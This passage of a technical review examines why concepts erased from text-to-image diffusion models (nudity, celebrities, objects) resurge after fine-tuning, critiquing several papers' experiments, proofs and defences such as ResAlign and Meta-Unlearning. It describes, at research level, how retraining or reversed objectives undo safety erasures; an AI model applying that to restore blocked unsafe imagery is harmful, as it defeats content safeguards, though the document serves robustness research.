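*TINA+* (2026) searched for starting noises that would bring back four concepts erased with ESD, then ran them through the models with an empty prompt. The noises showed little grouping by concept, but the activations in the middle of the U-Net formed four clear clusters. However, each concept had its own erased model, so the clusters could partly reflect differences between the models' weights. A test of all four concepts in one model would be more convincing.

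### Methods that swap in a substitute

*The Illusion of Unlearning* offers what George and colleagues describe as a preliminary explanation of instability in one family of methods, which they call mapping-based. These methods redirect the erased name to a substitute. For the golf ball, the team used UCE, MACE and SPM to map the name to "outdoor activity". The hidden-concept view fits these methods naturally, since redirecting the name need not remove the model's ability to draw the ball.

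The team's results show that the mapping cannot be the whole explanation. All three methods used the same substitute and went through the same ten rounds of fine-tuning, but the classifier's rate rose from 1% to 11% for UCE, from 0% to 15% for MACE, and from 29% to 53% for SPM, whose erasure had been incomplete from the start. The supplement describes the revival as evident for all three, although UCE and MACE never reached the team's thresholds. A few golf balls among a hundred images could make the revival evident while keeping the rate below those thresholds. ESD, which needs no named substitute, came back to 54%, so UCE and MACE were more stable than ESD on this concept.

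### Retraining on the erased concept

Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, deliberately tried to reverse erasure by ESD and UCE. They tested ten objects and five painters' styles in Stable Diffusion 1.4.

One of their two procedures was DreamBooth, a common technique for teaching a model a new subject from a few pictures. They ran it for 500 steps on pictures of the erased object. The other procedure reversed ESD and took about 200 steps. It trained the model toward the target

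$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c^*, t) + \gamma\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t)\right]$$

where $c$ names the erased concept, $c^*$ names something broader ("building" for "church"), and $\gamma$ sets the strength. An image classifier, ResNet-50, gave these average recognition rates for the ten objects, in percent:

| Erased with | Original model | After erasure | After DreamBooth | After reversed ESD |
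|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 74.88 | 0.48 | 46.98 | 76.68 |
| UCE | 74.88 | 11.24 | 58.25 | 48.80 |

Liu and Zhang conclude that both methods leave the underlying representations largely intact. The DreamBooth results alone can't establish that. After UCE, chainsaws rose from 0% to 98.5%, well above the original model's 77.25%, so the training must have added something. Golf balls fell from 68.5% to 15% after training on pictures of golf balls. A useful comparison would be how long DreamBooth takes to teach the same object to a model that has never seen it.

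What the reversed-ESD results show depends on which model supplied the predictions in the target. Liu and Zhang's notation indicates the original model, but their discussion refers to signals within the erased one. The original seems more likely, because in a model erased with ESD at its standard setting, the bracketed term points away from the concept, so adding it should deepen the erasure. If the original model did supply the target, the procedure copied the concept back from a model that still had it, and the full recovery to 76.68% is weak evidence about what had survived in the erased model.

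The style results are harder to use as evidence here because the scores after fine-tuning were too high to represent a simple return to the original state. After ESD erasure and DreamBooth fine-tuning, the average CLIP score for the five painters was 0.666, three times the original model's 0.219, and Caravaggio's score reached 0.971.

At most, these experiments show that the model kept the ability to draw the concept after erasure. They are not evidence of accidental resurgence, because both procedures trained the model on the erased concept itself.

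### What image classifiers can show

It is easier to see where a concept survives in a classifier, because a classifier clearly separates features from class names. Its earlier layers turn an image $x$ into a feature vector $\phi(x)$, and its last layer compares that vector with one weight vector $w_k$ per class. Gao, Unal and colleagues applied several unlearning methods, including SalUn, to classifiers and then examined the earlier layers and the last layer separately (*An Illusion of Unlearning?*, 2026).

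In a thoroughly trained classifier, $w_k$ points in nearly the same direction as the average feature vector of its class, $\mu_k$, measured from the overall average $\mu_G$. The distance between the two directions,

$$\left\|\frac{w_k}{\|w_k\|} - \frac{\mu_k - \mu_G}{\|\mu_k - \mu_G\|}\right\|$$

is then close to zero. After unlearning, it stayed small for the classes that the model was supposed to keep and grew large for the forgotten class. Gao and colleagues call this feature-classifier misalignment. They also got comparable forgetting when they trained only the last layer, which leaves the features completely unchanged. A classifier can therefore score zero on a class and still have everything it needs to recognise it.

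To measure what the features retained, the team froze them and trained a new last layer, called a linear probe, on labelled images that included the forgotten class. The table gives the probe's accuracy on forgotten classes, in percent, for three standard image collections. Without the probe, SalUn and the retrained model both scored 0% or close to it in the two single-class tests, and SalUn scored 3.4% in the 20-class test.

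| Model | CIFAR-10, 1 class | CIFAR-100, 1 class | Tiny-ImageNet, 20 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0 | 75.0 | 66.1 |
| After SalUn | 92.6 | 77.8 | 56.5 |
| Retrained without the classes | 77.4 | 85.2 | 30.4 |

High probe accuracy alone can't show that a class survived. The model in the last row was trained without the forgotten class, yet its features still separated that class well, and on CIFAR-100 it did better than the model that had supposedly hidden the class. Features learned from other animals and vehicles also help to pick out a new class. The gap between SalUn and the retrained model, about 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 26 on Tiny-ImageNet, is better evidence that the class survived.

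The general lesson carries over to diffusion models, where cross-attention plays a role similar to the last layer's in connecting names to features. The measurements do not apply, because a diffusion model has no class weights to compare with average features. Drawing something also takes more than telling it apart from other things, so features that distinguish Jennifer Aniston from nine other people might be far too crude to produce her portrait.

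### Hidden, or removed and quickly relearned

Comparing the erased model with one that never learned the concept shows whether the erasure hid the concept or removed it. If harmless fine-tuning makes the concept appear in the erased model but not in the other, the erasure only hid it. If both models need pictures of the concept, and learn it from them equally fast, the erasure removed it.

Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, ran this comparison on image classifiers. They made models unlearn a set of unusual aeroplane pictures, which cut accuracy on those pictures to about 50%. Further training on only the remaining data raised accuracy on the forgotten pictures to nearly 100% for several unlearning methods. A model that had never trained on those pictures stayed at about 50% after the same further training. Accuracy recovered less when the team replaced the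 remaining training data with images the models hadn't seen, which is closer to how people fine-tune image generators.

The resurgence experiments on Stable Diffusion lack this control. Retraining such a model without golf balls would cost far more than the experiments did, but the control could be run on a small diffusion model trained for the purpose. Until then, the best substitute is to fine-tune on data that doesn't contain the erased concept. When a model fine-tuned this way can generate Aniston again, that is strong evidence that the erasure had hidden the concept without removing it. The evidence is less clear for nudity, because a model might assemble it from related material.

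Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, checked directly whether erasure removes a concept, using tiny two-layer networks whose weights a person can read. The networks learn to recognise logical clauses, such as four particular inputs all being on. The researchers erased one clause and fine-tuned on the others. The erased clause came back in 83% of runs after a Task Vector erasure and in 46% after gradient ascent. In both cases, the weights that encoded it had barely changed direction. A third method trained a new network to imitate the old one without any examples of the clause. This left no trace of the original encoding, and fine-tuning on unrelated data never brought the clause back.

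Task Vector and gradient ascent are the same two approaches that seemed to come closest to destroying concepts in Stable Diffusion. The systems are very different, but the contrast is a reason not to treat a failed search for a concept as proof that it is gone.

The hidden-concept view explains why so little training can bring a concept back, because the model only has to repair a link. It does not predict which erasures will fail. In the searches with frozen weights, UCE left far more hidden than ESD-U did, but harmless fine-tuning brought golf balls back to only 11% after UCE. An edit confined to cross-attention can only hide a concept, yet some of these edits last. A defender of the view can reply that some breaks are harder to disturb than others. This is plausible and fits the different recovery rates in Kodama and colleagues' networks, but it leaves unexplained what harmless training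 does to the break. In those networks, the weights moved almost straight back along the path the erasure had taken, which random disturbance would not explain.

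## The view that later training pushes the weights back toward the concept

Even if an erased concept is still in the network, something has to reconnect it. One proposal is that fine-tuning itself reconnects the concept, because part of each weight change moves the weights back toward their original values, whatever the new pictures show.

In the first version of their paper, Suriyakumar and colleagues hypothesized that erasure leaves the weights too close to their original values, so a modest amount of fine-tuning shifts them back. To test this on MACE, they strengthened a term in its formula that keeps the edited matrices near the old ones. This increased resurgence when they had erased ten celebrities but had little effect when they had erased ships. Siddiqui and colleagues also found that, in image classifiers, the distance between the original and unlearned weights predicts how well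 the forgetting survives further training.

A short distance isn't enough, though, because the training must also move the weights in the right direction. The U-Net in Stable Diffusion 1.4 has about 860 million weights. With that many dimensions, a random step is almost exactly at right angles to the direction back toward the concept, with a typical cosine of about 0.00003. So either harmless training is systematically aligned with that direction, or the erasure is so fragile that moving the weights in almost any direction undoes it. Suriyakumar and colleagues later tried to prove, for a very simple model, that some movement back is unavoidable.

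### A diffusion model reduced to one matrix

In this model, an image is a vector $x_0$ of $d$ numbers. The fine-tuning images have average zero and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much they vary in each direction. Training mixes in noise:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $\alpha_t$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the image survives at timestep $t$. (It has nothing to do with guidance or the learning rate.) The noise $\epsilon$ has variance 1 in every direction. A single $d \times d$ matrix $W$ takes the place of the U-Net and predicts the noise as $Wx_t$, with the loss

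$$\mathcal{L}_t(W) = \mathbb{E}\,\|Wx_t - \epsilon\|^2$$

The model takes no prompt. A concept is a subspace $\mathcal{C}$, meaning a set of directions in image space, and the matrix $P_{\mathcal{C}}$ keeps only the part of a vector that lies in $\mathcal{C}$. Suriyakumar and colleagues represent perfect erasure as $P_{\mathcal{C}}W = 0$, which means the model's noise prediction has no component in $\mathcal{C}$. Another subspace, $\mathcal{S}$, with projection $P_{\mathcal{S}}$, represents the directions involved in the fine-tuning.

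Their gradient bound gives a minimum size for the part of the fine-tuning gradient that falls in the erased subspace:

$$\|P_{\mathcal{C}}\nabla_W\mathcal{L}_t\|_F \;\ge\; 2\sqrt{\gamma\,(1-\alpha_t)}, \qquad \gamma = \lambda_{\min}(P_{\mathcal{S}}P_{\mathcal{C}}P_{\mathcal{S}})$$

The symbol $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, and $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue. The number $\gamma$ measures how much $\mathcal{S}$ and $\mathcal{C}$ overlap.

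Their curvature bound turns the gradient into a minimum change of the weights, $\Delta W$. Let $G$ be the part of the gradient that lies in $\mathcal{C}$. In the form that the appendix proves, the bound reads

$$\|P_{\mathcal{C}}\Delta W\|_F \;\ge\; \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\|G\|_F}{\alpha_t\lambda_{\max}^{\mathcal{C}} + 1 - \alpha_t}$$

where $\lambda_{\max}^{\mathcal{C}}$ is the largest variance of the fine-tuning data in any direction within $\mathcal{C}$. The denominator reflects the curvature of the loss. Where the data vary little, the loss is flatter and the weights have to move further to reach its minimum.

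Suriyakumar and colleagues conclude from the two bounds that some resurgence is inevitable whenever the fine-tuning gradients overlap $\mathcal{C}$. They make this claim only for the linear setting.

### The gradient needs no overlap

The model is simple enough to give the gradient exactly. Differentiating the loss gives $\nabla_W\mathcal{L}_t = 2A$, with

$$A = \mathbb{E}\left[(Wx_t - \epsilon)\,x_t^{\top}\right] = W\Sigma_t - \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,I, \qquad \Sigma_t = \alpha_t\Sigma + (1-\alpha_t)I$$

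The matrix $\Sigma_t$ is the covariance of the noisy images. The second term of $A$ comes from the noise that each noisy image contains, since the noise is independent of the image itself. Now multiply by $P_{\mathcal{C}}$. The first term vanishes because $P_{\mathcal{C}}W = 0$, which leaves

$$P_{\mathcal{C}}\nabla_W\mathcal{L}_t = -2\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;P_{\mathcal{C}}$$

This expression is never zero as long as there is any noise. It contains neither $\mathcal{S}$ nor $\Sigma$, so pictures of trout, pictures of golf clubs and blank pictures all produce the same gradient in $\mathcal{C}$. The noise has a component in every direction, including those of the erased concept, and the loss penalises the model for leaving that component out of its prediction. It is therefore easier to show that the push is inevitable than Suriyakumar and colleagues suppose, but the push does not depend on the fine-tuning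 data.

Suriyakumar and colleagues published the paper in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026. In the preprint, the proofs of both bounds have gaps.

The gradient bound is trivial in every case of interest, because $\gamma$ is zero unless $\mathcal{S}$ and $\mathcal{C}$ both fill the entire space. The matrix $P_{\mathcal{S}}P_{\mathcal{C}}P_{\mathcal{S}}$ maps any vector orthogonal to $\mathcal{S}$ to zero, so its smallest eigenvalue is zero if such a vector exists. Suppose that images have two dimensions and that $\mathcal{S}$ and $\mathcal{C}$ are both the horizontal axis. The two subspaces overlap completely, but the matrix has eigenvalues 1 and 0, so the bound only guarantees that the gradient's size is at least zero.

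Ignoring the directions outside $\mathcal{S}$ when taking the smallest eigenvalue does not repair the proof, because the rest of it then fails. The proof splits a matrix into a part inside $\mathcal{S}$ and a part outside, projects both onto $\mathcal{C}$, and adds up their sizes as if the projected parts could not cancel, but they can. For example, if $\mathcal{S}$ is the horizontal axis and $\mathcal{C}$ the diagonal, the vector $(1, -1)$ has a sizeable horizontal part, but the projection of the whole vector onto the diagonal is zero. The proof also needs the whole gradient to lie within $\mathcal{S}$, which is unlikely because there is noise in every direction.

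As stated in the lemma, the curvature bound applies to any update confined to $\mathcal{C}$, but an update of zero meets that condition and violates the bound. The proof covers only a single gradient step of exactly the length that lowers the loss most. The proposition in the main text also seems to guarantee twice as much movement as the lemma supports.

### How far the weight moves, and how fast

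To see the factor of two at work, let $\mathcal{C}$ be a single direction in which the fine-tuning data have variance $\lambda$, uncorrelated with the other directions. Setting the gradient to zero gives the weight to which training converges:

$$w^* = \frac{\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}}{\alpha_t\lambda + 1 - \alpha_t}$$

With $\alpha_t = 0.9$, the lemma's bound is about 1.66 for a variance of 0.1 and 0.32 for a variance of 1. This is exactly the distance that the lemma's optimal step covers when the weight starts from zero. A bound twice as large would require the weight to move by at least 3.33 in the low-variance case, far past the best value, so the lemma's version is more reliable.

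Low-variance directions have further to go, as the curvature bound implies, and they also converge more slowly. *An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias in the Learning Dynamics of Diffusion Models* (2025) solves the training of a linear denoiser exactly. It shows that the weights for each direction approach their final values exponentially, at a rate of $\sigma^2 + \lambda$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise, so high-variance directions converge first. In the notation of Suriyakumar and colleagues, the corresponding rate is proportional to $\alpha_t\lambda + 1 - \alpha_t$, so the weight for a variance of 0.1 takes about five times as long to converge as the weight for a variance of 1.

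The low-variance and high-variance weights hardly differ early in training, because both start with the same gradient. After 1,000 plain gradient steps at a learning rate of 0.0001, the low-variance weight would have reached 0.062 and the high-variance weight 0.057. The absolute values don't apply to Stable Diffusion. But if real fine-tuning also stops long before convergence, the curvature bound is a poor predictor of which concepts return first.

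### An erased model that removes no noise

The condition $P_{\mathcal{C}}W = 0$ looks like a natural definition of erasure. However, $W$ predicts noise, and a weight of zero means that the model never treats anything in that direction as noise. The share of a noisy image's content along $\mathcal{C}$ that the model would remove is $\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,w$. With $\alpha_t = 0.9$, this gives:

| Model | Weight in $\mathcal{C}$ | Share treated as noise |
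|---|---|---|
| "Erased", with $P_{\mathcal{C}}W = 0$ | 0 | 0% |
| Fitted to data with variance 1 | 0.32 | 10% |
| Fitted to data with variance 0.1 | 1.66 | 53% |
| Fitted to data with no variance | 3.16 | 100% |

The last row describes what a developer would want from an erasure. A model trained on data that contain nothing along $\mathcal{C}$ treats everything in that direction as noise and removes it. The "erased" model removes nothing along $\mathcal{C}$, so it leaves that noise in the finished picture. If someone fine-tunes it on harmless images with no variation along $\mathcal{C}$, the weight climbs from 0 toward 3.16, and the model gets better at keeping that direction empty. Fine-tuning inevitably pushes the weight away from zero in this model, but that doesn't necessarily bring the concept back.

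The model also has no old concept to recover. Once $P_{\mathcal{C}}W = 0$, nothing in the matrix distinguishes a model that learned the concept and lost it from one that never learned it. Both have the same gradient, and if the rest of their weights agree, they train identically. The final weight depends only on the noise level and the new data. The equations therefore describe learning from new data, the alternative that an explanation of resurgence has to rule out. In the classifiers that Siddiqui and colleagues trained, further training helped with the forgotten pictures only if the model had once learned them, a difference the linear model cannot produce.

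A second layer could hold a trace of the erased concept. Suppose the weight in $\mathcal{C}$ is a product, $w = uv$, where $v$ stands for the features and $u$ for the link to them, and that erasure sets $u$ to zero but leaves $v$ at 1. With $\alpha_t = 0.9$, the gradient for $u$ is $-2\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,v$, or about −0.63. In a network that never learned the concept, $v$ might be 0.01, and the gradient would be a hundred times smaller. Harmless training would then restore the link much faster in the erased network. The gradient view and the hidden-concept view could therefore both be right, since the surviving features would make the gradient large enough to repair the link quickly. This is only a sketch, and it still leaves unclear what a zero weight means.

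Results for UCE fit the inevitability claim poorly. After Suriyakumar and colleagues used UCE to erase 100 celebrities and then fine-tuned every weight in the network, the detection rate rose from 0.1% to 0.3%. The claim could still be true, because the weights may move toward the concept without changing the pictures enough to be detected, but then it wouldn't help predict which erasures will fail.

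### Filling a gap in the data

An earlier version of the same paper describes an experiment with a different toy model. The "images" are single numbers, and the concept is the interval from −2 to −1. Suriyakumar and colleagues trained a small diffusion model on samples from a bell curve centred on −2, leaving out those in the interval. They then fine-tuned it on samples from a bell curve centred on −1, again leaving out those in the interval.

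Although neither dataset contained the concept, the first model still assigned the interval a little probability, and fine-tuning increased it. The team attributes this to diffusion models' tendency to learn smooth distributions, which fill in sharp gaps. They also trained versions with some of the forbidden samples included, and counted how many of 10,000 generated numbers fell in the interval. Fine-tuning raised this count by roughly the same amount regardless of how much of the concept remained after the earlier training.

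Suriyakumar and colleagues take the experiment as evidence that erasure suppresses a concept without fully removing it. The constant increase is evidence against this, since a larger remnant should give fine-tuning more to amplify. In the cleanest run, the model had also never seen the concept. The new data are concentrated at the edge of the gap, because the second bell curve peaks at −1. This kind of smoothing might explain why a model trained on people in swimwear produces nudity, but it is hard to see how it could make a model trained on trout and roses produce cars.

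### The inner product and its sign

A simpler argument needs no linear model. Let $\mathcal{L}_c$ be the ordinary training loss on pictures of the erased concept, with gradient $g_c$, and let $g_{\text{FT}}$ be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss. After one small step with step size $\eta$,

$$\mathcal{L}_c(\theta - \eta\,g_{\text{FT}}) \;\approx\; \mathcal{L}_c(\theta) - \eta\; g_{\text{FT}}\cdot g_c$$

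If the inner product $g_{\text{FT}}\cdot g_c$ is positive, the two gradients point partly the same way, so a training step on harmless pictures also lowers the loss on the erased concept and moves the weights toward resurgence. If the product is negative, the step strengthens the erasure. If it is zero, the step doesn't change the loss on the concept to first order.

The required sign flips if the second gradient, $g_e$, comes from the loss that the erasure method minimised, such as ESD's distance to its target. Lowering this loss strengthens the erasure, so resurgence requires $g_{\text{FT}}\cdot g_e$ to be negative.

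Papers on unlearning use both conventions. *How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) uses the loss on the forgotten data, so a positive product means worse forgetting. *Learning to Unlearn while Retaining* (2025) aims to maximize the product, because its "forget loss" is an objective that the method minimizes. Aladawi and colleagues, whose defence, Projected Gradient Unlearning, builds on this condition, credit it to George and colleagues. They write that a positive product increases the "unlearning loss" and so undoes the erasure. But by the formula above, a positive product lowers whichever loss it refers to. The erasure therefore weakens if they mean the loss on the concept, and strengthens if they mean the erasure loss.

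The condition applies only to one small step, so it can be badly wrong about the result of a whole fine-tuning run. The linear model gives an example. At the start, the gradients for pictures of the concept and for harmless pictures are the same within $\mathcal{C}$, so their product is positive. Suppose that the concept's pictures have variance 1 in this direction and the harmless ones have none, with $\alpha_t = 0.9$ as before. As the weight rises from 0 to 0.32, the loss on the concept falls from 1 to 0.9. But harmless training keeps pushing the weight toward 3.16, where the loss on the concept is 9.

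A full run requires adding up the products along the whole path. With an optimiser such as Adam, the actual weight change should replace $-\eta\,g_{\text{FT}}$, because rescaling each weight's gradient can change the sign of the total. The learning rate multiplies every term, so experiments that vary it are also relevant to this view.

The version that uses the erasure loss has another problem. UCE solves its least-squares problem exactly, so $g_e$ is zero and the product is zero for any fine-tuning data. Both are nearly zero for any method that trains its erasure loss close to a minimum. Near a minimum, a step in almost any direction raises the loss slightly, but it does so through the second-order term, which the approximation leaves out. The loss on pictures of the concept is therefore better for comparing datasets or methods.

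### Evidence from smaller networks

*Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) measured a related inner product in image classifiers. For each of CIFAR-10's ten classes, the researchers took a model that had unlearned the class and compared its average response to synthetic stand-ins for the class with its average response to real pictures of it. In their theory, the inner product of the two averages is a main factor in how much one training step on the stand-ins restores the class.

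The product was negative for every class in models retrained without that class, and usually near zero or positive in unlearned models. It therefore detects something that unlearning leaves behind, but it did not predict which unlearning method would fail. Models unlearned with Negative Gradient+ had positive products for several classes and relearned relatively little, while those unlearned with plain Negative Gradient had products near zero and consistently relearned more. This test differs from harmless fine-tuning because the products are of features rather than weight gradients, and the stand-ins imitate the forgotten class. Still, the result is a reason not to rank erasure methods by a one-step quantity.

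Kodama and colleagues measured how the weights moved in their two-layer logic networks. They considered two explanations for the return of an erased clause. Small random changes might be enough to undo a shallow erasure, or training on the other clauses might restore features that those clauses share with the erased one. For each neuron and clause, they calculated what fraction of the weight change during later fine-tuning lay along the same line as the change during erasure.

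After a Task Vector erasure and 60 passes of training on unrelated clauses, the average fraction was between 0.96 and 1.00. For a clause with four variables, a random change would average about 0.42. The team concludes that random drift does not explain the recovery well.

However, the fraction was almost as high for control clauses that had not been erased, and their weights moved about as far. Fine-tuning therefore seems to reverse the erasure's effects across the whole network, without specifically favoring the missing clause. The fraction is also a ratio of lengths, so it can't distinguish movement toward the original weights from movement further away, although the return of many clauses suggests movement toward them. The variables in a clause also play nearly interchangeable roles, so almost any training might raise or lower their weights together, which would be enough to put both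 changes on one line. This is probably not the full explanation, because the fraction stayed high when clauses shared variables and the variables' roles were less alike.

A general reversal would make sense if erasure also damages things it was supposed to leave alone. Ordinary training would then repair those things and bring back the erased concept too, because it shares weights with them. In image generators, this explanation fits EraseDiff, which badly damaged image quality and showed strong resurgence. It fits ESD less well, because ESD left quality mostly intact in the SPQR benchmark, yet the concepts it erased still returned in other studies.

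### What nobody has measured in Stable Diffusion

The evidence that Suriyakumar and colleagues and Aladawi and colleagues offer from Stable Diffusion consists of detection rates and revival points. These show that a concept came back but do not show which way the weights moved. The most direct test would compare three sets of weights: the original $\theta^*$, the erased $\theta_{\text{er}}$ and the fine-tuned $\theta_{\text{ft}}$. The cosine

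$$\cos\varphi = \frac{(\theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_{\text{er}})\cdot(\theta^* - \theta_{\text{er}})}{\|\theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_{\text{er}}\|\;\|\theta^* - \theta_{\text{er}}\|}$$

is positive if fine-tuning moved the weights back toward the original model and negative if it moved them further away. Researchers who run a resurgence experiment already have all three sets. The view predicts a cosine well above the chance level of 0.00003 after ESD, and a higher one in runs where the concept returned than in runs where it did not.

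It would also help to fine-tune the original model on the same pictures and measure how far it moves along the same line. That model has no erasure to undo, so if it moves just as far in the same direction, the movement is an ordinary effect of the data and is not evidence of a pull toward the missing concept.

The inner product $g_{\text{FT}}\cdot g_c$ also takes little compute to estimate, because it needs only the gradients for a few batches of harmless pictures and a few batches showing the concept. A car-erased model would be a good first test. If the product stays near zero throughout training on the trout pictures that brought cars back, something other than aligned gradients must have restored the cars.

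## The view that erasure can be trained to survive fine-tuning

If harmless training pushes a model's weights back toward an erased concept, a developer could account for that during the erasure. Most methods, including ESD and UCE, have objectives that measure only what the model does when the erasure ends. Li and colleagues suspect that erasures fail because these objectives ignore nearby weights that still produce the concept, which a few hundred steps of ordinary training can reach. On this view, a better objective could prevent resurgence.

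Since October 2024, four groups have proposed ways to make erasure survive fine-tuning. Each method is based on a hypothesis about why erased concepts return, so its results also test that hypothesis.

### Rehearsing the fine-tuning

Li and colleagues' ResAlign simulates later fine-tuning while it erases. With $\theta_{\text{FT}}$ for the weights after someone has fine-tuned the model and $\mathcal{L}_c$, as before, for the ordinary training loss on pictures of the unwanted content, it minimises

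$$-(1-\beta)\,\mathcal{L}_c(\theta)\;-\;\beta\,\mathcal{L}_c(\theta_{\text{FT}})\;+\;\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}}(\theta)$$

The first term makes the model worse at generating the unwanted content now, and the second makes it worse at this after fine-tuning. The third keeps the model's predictions for harmless prompts close to those of the original model.

The second term is difficult to optimise because the developer has to know how a small change in $\theta$ would alter $\theta_{\text{FT}}$, which is the product of many training steps. Tracing the effect through every step takes so much memory that one A100 GPU can handle only three steps of Stable Diffusion 1.4. ResAlign therefore replaces the run with a single problem that should have roughly the same answer:

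$$\theta_{\text{FT}} \approx \arg\min_{\theta'}\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{FT}}(\theta') + \frac{1}{2\gamma}\|\theta' - \theta\|^2$$

The fine-tuned weights fit the new data but pay a price for moving away from where they started. The smallest value of this sum, seen as a function of $\theta$, is called the Moreau envelope. Setting the gradient to zero gives $\theta_{\text{FT}} = \theta - \gamma\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{FT}}(\theta_{\text{FT}})$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $\theta$ and applying the chain rule shows that the gradient ResAlign needs, $x$, solves

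$$(I + \gamma H)\,x = g$$

where $g$ is the gradient of $\mathcal{L}_c$ at the fine-tuned weights and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the fine-tuning loss there. $H$ is far too large to store, but multiplying it by a vector is cheap. ResAlign starts from $x_0 = 0$ and computes $x_{k+1} = g - \gamma H x_k$ five times.

In a direction where the fine-tuning loss has curvature $h$, the exact solution is $g/(1+\gamma h)$. Where the curvature is high, later training will pull the weight to about the same value wherever it starts, so there is little point in adjusting it now. With $g = 1$, $\gamma = 1$ and $h = 0.5$, the five rounds give 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.625 and 0.688, close to the exact solution of 0.667. If $h$ were above 1, the results would swing further from the solution each round. Li and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 1 and report that the rounds converge quickly, but that larger values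 of $\gamma$ make training less stable.

Erasure trained against only one kind of fine-tuning may not survive others. ResAlign therefore uses a form of meta-learning that averages the gradients from several randomly chosen simulated fine-tuning runs before each update. The runs last between 5 and 30 steps and vary in learning rate, optimiser, loss and whether they use full fine-tuning or LoRA. The training images also vary, and some of their prompts come from collections of unsafe prompts, so the simulations include users who train on explicit images.

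### How well ResAlign holds

Li and colleagues tested ResAlign with the same 200-step procedure that reversed much of the erasure by ESD and AdvUnlearn. The table shows the percentage of images that NudeNet flagged and how long each erasure took.

| Method | Before fine-tuning | After DreamBench++ | After DiffusionDB | Erasure time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 6.8 | 16.6 | 22.1 | 14 |
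| AdvUnlearn | 1.8 | 10.4 | 29.8 | 210 |
| LCFDSD-NG | 7.9 | 22.4 | 24.7 | 38 |
| ResAlign | 0.1 | 1.9 | 6.9 | 58 |

Some unsafe content still came back. After fine-tuning on DiffusionDB, ResAlign produced unsafe content at about the same rate as ESD did before any fine-tuning. DiffusionDB also supplied some of the prompts for the simulated fine-tuning runs, although the team checked that the two selections did not overlap. ResAlign did better after fine-tuning on DreamBench++, which supplied none of those prompts, so familiarity with the source cannot explain the result.

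Most of the improvement seems to come from varying the simulated data. Without rehearsal, the same erasure loss left a rate of 22.7% after fine-tuning on DreamBench++. Rehearsing lowered the rate to 18.3%, varying the data lowered it to 3.2%, and varying the training recipe lowered it to 1.9%. Even with this variety, using an approximation that ignores $H$ to save compute raised the rate after fine-tuning on DiffusionDB from 7% to 16%.

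ResAlign barely affects the quality of ordinary images, but it can produce wavy mosaics or distorted bodies in response to unsafe prompts and some innocent prompts that resemble them. Li and colleagues warn that some people may find these pictures distressing. Developers can avoid them by using ESD's loss inside ResAlign, but this weakens the protection. With ESD's loss, the rate of unsafe images was 6.1% before fine-tuning, 8.2% after fine-tuning on DreamBench++ and 11.8% after fine-tuning on DiffusionDB. These runs used LoRA, whereas the table reports results for full fine-tuning, so comparing the two does not show how much ResAlign adds to plain ESD.

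### Flat regions and random steps

Li and colleagues offer a theory of why this works. They treat fine-tuning as a small random displacement of the weights, $\sigma z$, where $z$ averages zero and has no preferred direction among the $d$ weights. If $\mathcal{L}_e = -\mathcal{L}_c$ is the erasure loss, its expected rise is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}_e(\theta + \sigma z) - \mathcal{L}_e(\theta)\right] \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{2d}\,\text{Tr}\!\left(\nabla^2\mathcal{L}_e(\theta)\right)$$

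The trace on the right is the sum of the curvature in all directions. According to this explanation, older methods leave the model at a narrow minimum, where almost any change to the weights increases the loss, while ResAlign finds a flatter one.

The derivation assumes that the displacement averages zero, which makes the first-order term, an inner product, vanish. That term would be present if harmless training pushed systematically toward the concept, so the assumption rules out the main rival explanation without testing it. In Kodama and colleagues' logic networks, the movement was far from random. A low trace also implies flatness only where no direction curves downward. Elsewhere, large positive and negative curvatures can cancel, as Li and colleagues acknowledge.

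One could test the theory by adding random noise the size of a fine-tuning update to an ESD-erased model and checking whether nudity returns. Li and colleagues do not report this test. ResAlign's success neither confirms nor rules out the theory, because its simulated runs follow real gradients and so prepare the model for systematic weight changes as well as random ones.

### Making the concept costly to relearn

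Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024) designed the earliest of the four repairs, described in *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models*, to stop people from deliberately retraining a model on the erased concept, rather than to protect against harmless fine-tuning. (This is not the Gao of the classifier study.) They suspected that relearning is easy partly because the model keeps related harmless concepts, such as skin in the case of nudity. Their method tries to make those related concepts degrade if someone retrains the model on the erased one.

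Meta-Unlearning works on two levels. An inner loop fine-tunes a copy of the model on pictures of the erased concept. An outer loop then adjusts the original weights so that this fine-tuning goes badly. With $\tau$ as the inner step size, $g_c$ as the gradient on the erased concept and $g_r$ as the gradient on retained data, the outer objective is approximately

$$-\mathcal{L}_c(\theta) + \tau\,\|g_c\|^2 + \tau\zeta\; g_c \cdot g_r$$

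Minimising the first term keeps the model bad at generating the concept, and minimising the second shrinks the gradient that relearning would follow. Minimising the third, which has weight $\zeta$, pushes the inner product below zero, so that a training step toward generating nudity makes the model worse at drawing people.

An inner product is symmetric, so if $g_c \cdot g_r$ is negative, a small step of training on the retained data should also strengthen the erasure. A defence against deliberate relearning should therefore protect against harmless fine-tuning too, at least if the new data resembles the retained data.

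Gao and colleagues tested this case, although they had not designed the method for it. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 for 300 steps on pictures of dogs, cats, desks, houses and trees. With plain ESD-U, the share of nude images rose from 6.3% to 14.8%, and with Meta-Unlearning added it rose from 0% to 4.2%. For UCE, the share rose from 16.9% to 26.8% without Meta-Unlearning and from 1.4% to 4.2% with it. Meta-Unlearning helped, but harmless training still weakened the erasure. Perhaps the inner product was not negative for this data. The team tracked it in only one cross-attention layer, where it showed a noisy downward trend.

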